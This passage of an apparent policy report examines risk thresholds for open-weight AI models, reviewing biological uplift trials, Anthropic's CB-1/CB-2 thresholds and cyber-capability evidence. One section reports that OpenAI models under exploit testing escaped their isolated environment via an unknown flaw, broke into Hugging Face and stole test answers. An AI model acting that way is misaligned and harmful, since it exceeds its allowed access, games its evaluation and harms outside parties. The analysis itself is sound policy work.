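Ziosi and colleagues call the gradual version of this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparison with earlier AI systems can make intolerable risks seem normal. Williams and colleagues add that the change could be sudden if one reckless release led many companies to relax their safeguards at once. The European transport rule largely avoids the problem because it allows no increase in risk and because new trains eventually replace old ones, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already in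 circulation.

Supporters of relative limits can reply that defences improve too. A model that scores 78 in two years might do less harm than one that scores 58 today, if people have fixed the flaws it would exploit. This is a good reply if someone has checked the defences, but a poor one if developers merely assume they have improved.

They can also reply that an absolute limit would have failed anyway. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If nine developers stop at 55 and the tenth doesn't, attackers use the tenth developer's model and everyone loses the benefits of the models the other nine would have released. This is a real drawback of acting alone, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers also allow for models they merely expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because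 it thinks the others will.

A third reply is to keep the relative limit and also review the total increase. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. In the example, a reviewer might compare every model with the original 58 and allow a total rise of 10. The first five releases would pass, and the sixth, at 70, would not. This works because it adds an absolute limit of 68 to the relative one.

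The review has to cover every developer, because no company in the example published more than one model. It also has to happen often enough, because a reviewer who arrives after the tenth release can stop the eleventh but can't withdraw the first ten. Alaga and Chen therefore want developers to prepare ways to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list accumulated risk across the industry as an open problem, and nobody seems to be responsible for measuring it.

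### Choosing the baseline

In the earlier example of the two developers, 45 people in 100 finished the stand-in task with the new model, and the baselines were a search engine and the best open-weight model. We can add a closed model that is more capable than both models but refuses most dangerous requests.

| Baseline | Finishers per 100 | Extra finishers with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 30 | 15 |
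| Best open-weight model | 43 | 2 |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 32 | 13 |
| Same closed model with safeguards off | 50 | −5 |

A search engine is the most stable baseline, and comparing against it shows how much AI has added in total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice, then adds the models' contribution. But real attackers now have AI, so comparison with a search engine becomes less realistic each year. It also attributes to a new model all the help that existing models already give.

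The best open-weight model is a better baseline for judging what this release would change, because attackers can already use that model without safeguards. But this baseline also lets small increases accumulate.

The comparison most often misleads when the existing model is closed, because attackers can't use that model without its safeguards. If those safeguards work, the closed model barely helps attackers, and the new open model gives them 13 extra finishers. A developer might still argue that its open model is safe to publish because closed models are already more capable. The last row of the table appears to support this by showing attackers worse off with the open model, but it counts the closed model's ability without safeguards. That ability matters less to the comparison as the safeguards improve.

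If the closed model's safeguards are easy to bypass, the model becomes a fairer baseline. Kapoor and colleagues were right to insist that researchers test those safeguards rather than assume they work. Even if the safeguards are weak, the closed developer can fix them later, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. Their scores are evidence that attackers could already get similar help, whereas the closed model's score shows only that a model with similar ability existed, possibly behind safeguards.

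*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. A relative limit can't meet that standard unless it names its baseline. It would be sensible for developers to report uplift over both a search engine and the best open-weight model. Adding the second comparison usually requires only one more group of volunteers.

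### Society's defences as part of the limit

How much harm a model does also depends on the obstacles an attacker faces. Tse and colleagues, who argue for lower thresholds for open models, include these obstacles in the threshold itself. They assess the danger from a model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they would use it. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

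In the earlier example, suppose that companies selling synthetic DNA begin checking every order for dangerous sequences. The absolute limit might reasonably rise from 55 to 65, and the model that scores 60 could go ahead. The absolute limit rises because attackers are now less likely to succeed, whereas a relative limit might rise merely because another company has published a dangerous model.

The limit could also fall again if governments stopped enforcing the checks or attackers found suppliers that ignored them. The weights would still be available, so a developer has to judge whether the defences will last. It also has to consider countries with weak defences, since people can download the model anywhere.

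Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and argue that resilience should be central to managing AI risk. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't rely mainly on keeping those models away from dangerous people or on training the models to behave well. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to reform institutions so they can cope with advanced AI.

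The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to other transformative technologies such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe resilience as a way for policymakers to adapt to effects they could not foresee, without having to predict or prevent every harm.

None of this rules out a weapons limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they favour a broad mix of defences, but they object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. They do not say in their essay how much weapons uplift would justify withholding a model.

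Adapting after the event is hardest in biology, where Amodei fears that attack could be quick while defence takes years. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of the best case for defence. He also worried that attackers might need only widely available materials. The objection also applies to the essay on resilience, which appeared in November.

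This argument is strongest against plans that depend on responding to an outbreak. Much of biological resilience comes from earlier measures, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for unusual infections. These could stop or contain an attack without waiting for a new vaccine. But they take years to put in place, and screening would help less if attackers could manage with widely available materials. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether producing a weapon remains difficult once a model has supplied the knowledge.

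If Amodei is even roughly right, withholding dangerous biological models complements work on defences by allowing more time for it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for cyber defenders. A gap of four to seven months may be long enough to repair many software flaws, but it is far too short to prepare for a pandemic. A limit on dangerous biological models would therefore give defenders enough time only if open developers also kept to it, probably for years.

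## How biological and chemical uplift is measured and disputed

Developers can keep to a limit on dangerous biological models only if they can tell when a model has reached it. They draw on three kinds of evidence:

1. Knowledge tests. A developer puts written questions to the model and compares its score with that of human specialists. This is easy to repeat with each new model, but it doesn't measure uplift.
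2. Controlled trials. Researchers compare people with and without the model on a harmless or purely written task. This measures uplift directly but is slow and expensive, so most trials have been small.
3. Expert judgement. Specialists question the model themselves, or grade plans that other people have written with its help. This is the only way to assess the whole route to a weapon, but specialists disagree, and outsiders can't check their work because the plans have to stay secret.

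### Tests that models have outgrown

A low score on a knowledge test is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer a specialist's questions is unlikely to be much help in guiding someone through making a weapon.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, includes results from a set of virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%, both well above the expert average, which Anthropic had set as its threshold for a notable ability.

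Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 out of 1 for two longer virology exercises. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91, and Mythos Preview, the newer model, scored 0.81 and 0.94. Mythos Preview passed an exercise that Opus 4.6 had failed, but a difference of 0.02 is unlikely to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer helps to distinguish them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card omits the chemical and biological tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Anthropic conceded that, without its most objective tests, it had to rely more on trends and on people's impressions of the model.

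Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has a harder test, an unpublished design exercise that it has given to 57 leading specialists since 2018. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of them, but not as well as the best. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing a new biological weapon, so the result is at most an early warning.

### The missing control group

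The public dispute over biological uplift began with a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, who asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to use chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But the study could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group using the internet without a chatbot. The students might have learned just as much from a search engine.

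*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this study and the ones that followed. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a model. OpenAI ran a similar exercise with 50 PhD biologists and 50 undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published too little for anyone else to judge the claim. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in all three.

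Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. They also argued that information is only an early step, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. No study had shown that better information led to success at those later stages. They wanted researchers to assess the whole chain of events before governments built policy on one part of it.

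Peppin and colleagues were right about the need for a control group, and nearly all later researchers have included one. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which both later signed the open letter on open weights, but that does not weaken the case for control groups. Their reading of the newer studies is less secure. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so two statistically insignificant results are weak evidence that there is no effect. They partly allowed for this by describing AI-assisted biological harm as a future risk rather than an immediate one, and by writing that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

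### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to fill that gap. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, attempting five harmless tasks that together stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models beforehand. The only laboratory instruction staff gave was on safety, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

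The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

Fewer people finished than almost anyone had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

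Hong and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis they had not planned in advance. They pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people, and used it to predict the effect on a "typical" task of this kind. They estimated that a novice with an AI model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

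If 20 in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate implies that 28 could do it with a model. At the bottom of the interval, only 15 could, so the model would have hindered them, perhaps by misleading them or wasting their time. At the top, 52 could. The interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, which would be a serious gain. The trial had too few successes to distinguish between these possibilities.

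The values in the interval are not all equally likely. Under the analysis's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little. The figure also applies to a hypothetical typical task. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The partial results suggest more benefit from the models. At the most basic biological task, growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people get started and get further before getting stuck.

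The novices still found the models frustrating. The models could give sensible step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact technical choices, and a beginner had little chance of spotting the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a photograph to them. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

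People could draw opposite conclusions from the trial. A sceptic would point to the core result and to the forecasters, who had expected models to more than double the success rate. Someone more worried would point to the 21 steps and add that eight weeks is not long for a determined attacker. The trial also left out some difficulties an attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but imposed others, such as a ban on studying at home.

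The safest conclusion from the absolute numbers is that the best models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary people into competent virologists. Even with those models and a fully equipped laboratory, 73 of 77 novices failed to complete the core tasks. But five people completed them without a model, so the baseline was not zero.

The trial also tested models that are now old. Active Site, which ran it, describes the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a snapshot to compare with later results. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used the same basic comparison with complete beginners but was much smaller. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the large trial with late-2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence is well over a year out of date.

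### Much larger gains on a computer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biological problems for up to 13 hours.

The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures. Zhang and colleagues describe its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds ratio, and the accuracies they report fit that reading. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, while the odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, from 1:19 to a little over 1:5. Reading 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies would therefore exaggerate the gain slightly. On either reading the gain is large, and the interval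 is well above 1.

Accuracy was low in both groups partly because the marking was strict. On several tests, participants had to pick every true statement from a list of at least four, and a partly correct answer earned no credit in the main score. On one such virology test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

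On one of the eight sets the gain disappeared. People with models scored 0.53 and people without them 0.58, which is too close to count as a difference. Everybody had received the published paper that the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and understanding the relevant material, and someone who already has the right document gains less. (A missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected this set, so one shouldn't lean on it too heavily.)

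The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with model assistance scored 25%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers. Checking is usually a good habit, but beginners who overrule a more accurate model will often be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found that about nine in ten participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and inferred that safeguards barely hindered misuse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from participants not mentioning a problem, especially since they were answering test questions and not asking for a weapon.

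Both teams used models from mid-2025, several of them the same, so better technology can't explain why one found a large gain and the other a small and uncertain one. The most obvious explanation is that bench work requires manual skill, judgement by eye and practice, which are hard to convey in text. In a written test, an expert has also done part of the novice's work by deciding what the question is, while a beginner whose laboratory experiment has failed may not know what to ask.

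In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternately with and without the models, so the study collected many answers from few people. The other 47 participants usually did one long problem each. The study is good evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, but it cannot show how many of those novices could then do anything in a laboratory.

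### Plans written by trained biologists

People who already have laboratory skills might benefit more from a model, since they have less left to learn. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no experience of biological weapons or defence against them. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology already in the scientific literature. Six used only the internet, and twelve also had a version of the model without its safeguards.

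On a scale from 0 to 1, the biologists with the model averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37. Anthropic describes the improvement as significant. Graders also checked for 18 possible critical failures, which are mistakes bad enough that the procedure could not work. Procedures written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 in those written with Opus 4.6.

The value of a reduction from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures is hard to judge. One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, and even the best attempt had two, so by that standard every participant failed. Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8. But a skilled team could find and correct mistakes by trying the procedure, and would probably finish sooner with two to find than with six, while a novice might never recover from the first.

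The groups were also small enough for chance to matter. In an earlier trial, people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group with Opus 4.6, perhaps because the earlier group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists added little or nothing to its performance.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used the model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the results. The graders judged that no plan had both gained a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. They rated the results about the same as those from earlier models. Some noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without pointing out the flaws.

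Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model directly and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide. The median rating was 2, though two of the biologists gave it a 3. Nobody gave it a 4.

Several of these specialists thought the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One of them suggested that this was because people are bad at noticing mistakes outside their own field. This is a problem for expert judgement in general, because the people best able to find errors in an answer are those who needed it least.

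### Whether to worry about novices or experts

Critics of the laboratory trial have argued that it tested the wrong people. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* (2026) argues that experts will reach dangerous abilities before novices do and matter more, so researchers should study realistic attackers. OpenAI had made a similar distinction in 2024 when, according to Peppin and colleagues, it judged that its o1 model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lack.

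The argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that an attack would require. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model raises those people's chance of success from 50% to 60%, and raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 for three million people who have a relevant degree but little practical experience. If everyone in both groups tried, there would be 3,000 extra successes in the first group and 6,000 in the second.

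Almost nobody in either group would try, and the comparison assumes that both groups are equally unlikely to. It also leaves out the possibility that an expert could make something much worse. But it shows why a small change among novices could matter and why it would be hard to detect in a trial. With 77 people in a group and a success rate of 3 in 1,000, the most likely number of successes is zero.

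Researchers have tested novices in the laboratory and have had experienced biologists write plans. None of the trials described here measured how much a model helps experienced biologists with laboratory work, where they might gain the most. Paying experts for their time would make such a trial expensive, and it might need harder tasks that come closer to dangerous work.

### The burden of proof

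Because the evidence is so uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues head their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and want governments to establish how a model causes harm before acting. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that developers and governments must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards.

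Under these two rules, developers who agree about the laboratory trial's data can still make different decisions. The trial's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that acts only when danger is shown, meaning that the whole interval lies above 1, would release its model as planned. One that acts unless danger is ruled out, meaning that the whole interval lies below 2, would add safeguards or hold the model back.

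The rules also give developers different reasons to test. If a developer has to act only on proof of danger, a small, sloppy trial suits it, because such a trial will almost never prove anything. If it has to rule danger out, it has a reason to run a better trial, because a small one leaves the question open and the developer must pay for precautions. This is an advantage of the second rule, but its weakness is that no trial can rule out every danger, so someone has to decide how much reassurance is enough.

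The right rule depends partly on how much is lost in a false alarm. If p is the probability that a model gives serious uplift, H is the harm that would follow and C is the loss caused by the precaution, it makes sense to act when p × H is greater than C. A closed developer may only have to run a filter that inconveniences some legitimate biologists, so even a small p is enough. An open-weight developer may have to give up publishing the weights, which makes C larger, but H is probably larger too, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

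Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 applied to any model that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reported that tests could not rule out this level of uplift for Opus 4, so the company released it that month with those safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said internal tests had found the model better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons, according to a news report that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

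Hong and colleagues began their trial a few weeks later, with Opus 4 among the models, and found no significant gain on the core tasks. This suggests that written tests had made the danger from novices look more imminent than it was. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the company had acted on the grounds that it couldn't exclude serious uplift, and the trial didn't exclude it either.

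### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy, with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. For both, the company measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

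In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it would still apply the safeguards for the lower threshold, CB-1, even though it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed that threshold. The specialists' median rating was 2, the level Anthropic had chosen in advance as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability.

Anthropic seems to require something closer to proof at the higher threshold, CB-2. It treated top ratings from at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, as the sign that a model had CB-2 ability. None of them gave Mythos Preview that rating, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short because it was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones.

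CB-2 originally covered any model that could "significantly help" a threat actor such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic admitted in the same card that, read very literally, this wording already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make scientists more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the text to match its intent. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the revised version requires that a model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

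Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, and a threshold that a good search tool might cross is indeed not much use. But the new threshold is also much harder to reach. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is uncomfortably close to the old description of CB-2. An unclear result was enough for Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous in 2025, but not in 2026 under the higher threshold.

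This may be partly because the classification now makes less practical difference. A model at CB-1 already has filters that block dangerous biological requests, and those filters also hinder anyone trying to design a new weapon. They may be less adequate against the skilled, well-funded groups that CB-2 concerns.

Later models have followed the same pattern. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections, again treating it as having CB-1 abilities, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 abilities, whereas it had often said only that it was treating a model as if it did. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Fable 5.2, the version open to all users, is the same underlying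 model with stronger biological safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

By late 2026, a leading developer had concluded that its models could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon. That conclusion rests mainly on tests, written plans and expert opinion. No public laboratory trial has confirmed it. The only large trial found that models helped much less than people expected, but it tested models several generations older.

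Outside reviewers have mostly questioned the methods, not the verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), which examined the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. It recommended that Anthropic develop new automated tests with outside help, run larger trials with people, and let independent experts assess the risk. Anthropic currently chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and interprets the results for a model it sells.

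### The thin evidence on chemical weapons

Most safety frameworks treat chemical and biological weapons together, but the published evidence is almost entirely about biology. None of the trials described above included a chemical task. Six of the seven kinds of chemical and biological evaluation listed in the Mythos Preview card cover only biology. The seventh, in which specialists question the model, covers both.

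The chemical part of that exercise involved two people with long experience of defence against chemical weapons. They considered scenarios with more than 3,000 casualties, worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks. Anthropic reports only that their findings were similar to the biologists', which would mean that the model was good at combining published knowledge and weak at anything new. The company gives no separate scores for chemistry and describes no control group. It evidently takes the risk seriously, since it monitors for chemical misuse and blocks the most dangerous chemical requests.

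Biological uplift results are a poor substitute for evidence about chemical uplift. Growing cells and making a hazardous chemical are different skills, and somebody who struggles with one may manage the other. The harm from a chemical also depends more on how much an attacker can make and deliver than the harm from a biological agent does. There is very little public evidence on whether a model's advice matters less than equipment and supplies.

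Combined thresholds hide this gap. CB-1 covers chemical "and/or" biological weapons, so a model can reach it through biology alone, and an outsider can't tell from the label whether the model would help a chemical attacker. A developer that promised to withhold weights at a combined threshold could in practice be promising something only about biology. A chemical version of the novice trial, with harmless reactions in place of dangerous ones, would be a sensible first step.

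## Cyber capability, which attackers and defenders both want

Researchers can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by having it attack a copy of real software on an isolated machine. They cannot run a comparable experiment with a biological weapon, so the evidence on cyberattacks is much better. But it is harder to agree on a limit for cyber capability, because defenders want the same ability that makes a model dangerous.

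A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. The attacker then writes an exploit, while the defender writes a fix, called a patch. A model that can find one dangerous mistake in a million lines of code can therefore help both with the first step.

Software companies can send out patches within days, so a developer that publishes a model with strong cyber abilities can hope it will help defenders more than attackers.

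### Whether defenders need the same models

The July 2026 open letter on Microsoft's website relies on this hope when it asks for defenders to have models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. It also says that open weights let many separate teams find and fix flaws. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia argues that defenders respond more slowly if they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure.

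There is good evidence that models help defenders find flaws. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.AI reported that its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

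But neither result depended on published weights. Mythos Preview was a closed model, and Z.AI announced its figures while GLM-5.3's weights were still private. The better argument for openness is that it lets other people check software that no selected partner would get to. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, makes this argument about older systems that receive little attention. A flaw that has survived for 40 years suggests that there are many such systems.

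The main objection is that finding a flaw does not repair it. Somebody has to confirm the report, write a patch and test it, and then every user has to install it. Attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program, its maker issues a patch after three days, and 900 of them install it within two weeks. The other 100 remain exposed, and a model that can turn a published flaw into a working exploit in an afternoon makes them much easier to attack.

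Those figures are invented, and there is less evidence for the objection than for the benefits. The 40-year-old flaws show how long a flaw can go unnoticed, but not how long people leave a known one unrepaired. The totals from Anthropic and Z.AI, which support the benefits side, count flaws found, whether or not anyone fixed them.

There is some evidence that attackers use open tools as well. The security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this only suggests that the attacker used an open one. In a separate industry letter of August 2026, the signatories predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months, but also pointed to new ways for defenders to fix weaknesses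 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The letter's claim is therefore most convincing for organisations that can patch quickly, and much less so for a small hospital that runs old software and has nobody to update it. Publishing a powerful model may well make those organisations safer and the hospital less safe, and a single measure of cyber uplift would not show this difference.

### The breach of Hugging Face

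In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI tested some of these arguments in practice. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could build exploits. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters so that it could measure their maximum capability.

The test environment had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its systems and took the answers.

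The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a later technical report by OpenAI. Hugging Face detected it with help from its own AI monitoring, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, and later conceded that it could have reacted sooner.

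Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that investigators first tried to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with commercial closed models. The providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

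The case supports Nvidia's argument about infrastructure more than the letter's demand for comparable capabilities. GLM-5.2 scores less than a third as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on a leading test of exploit building, yet it was good enough to investigate an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger model. A limit that kept only the weights of stronger models private would not have hindered Hugging Face's investigation. It might hinder other defensive tasks, since reading a record of an attack is probably easier than finding the flaw beforehand.

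Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. As an alternative, closed developers could relax those safeguards for vetted defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach, though access would have been more useful two weeks earlier. These programmes also leave defenders dependent on an outside company and don't help anyone who fails the vetting.

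Nvidia also says, correctly, that the risk of AI cyberattacks is not unique to open systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and one of them was never going to be released, so no limit on publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

### How far open models trail

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how much of a head start closed models give defenders. It matched each open model with an earlier closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

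AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a long attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. AISI based its estimate of a four to seven month gap on these comparisons and similar ones with a DeepSeek model. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

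CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The open models were cheaper too. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far, cost $1.19.

The estimate may be too long or too short. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller. But two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances AISI had ever seen, and no open model in the study had matched them. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon one would.

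### Kimi K3

Moonshot made the first of the year's three most revealing releases. It offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released a joint assessment on 23 July, the day before the open letter. Moonshot then published the weights as promised, but under a restrictive licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

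*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3's score of 32% includes credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash, so it does not mean that the model succeeded on a third of the flaws. The last and most serious step is to run any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 did not manage this on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models managed it on about 20.

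Kimi K3 did better on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

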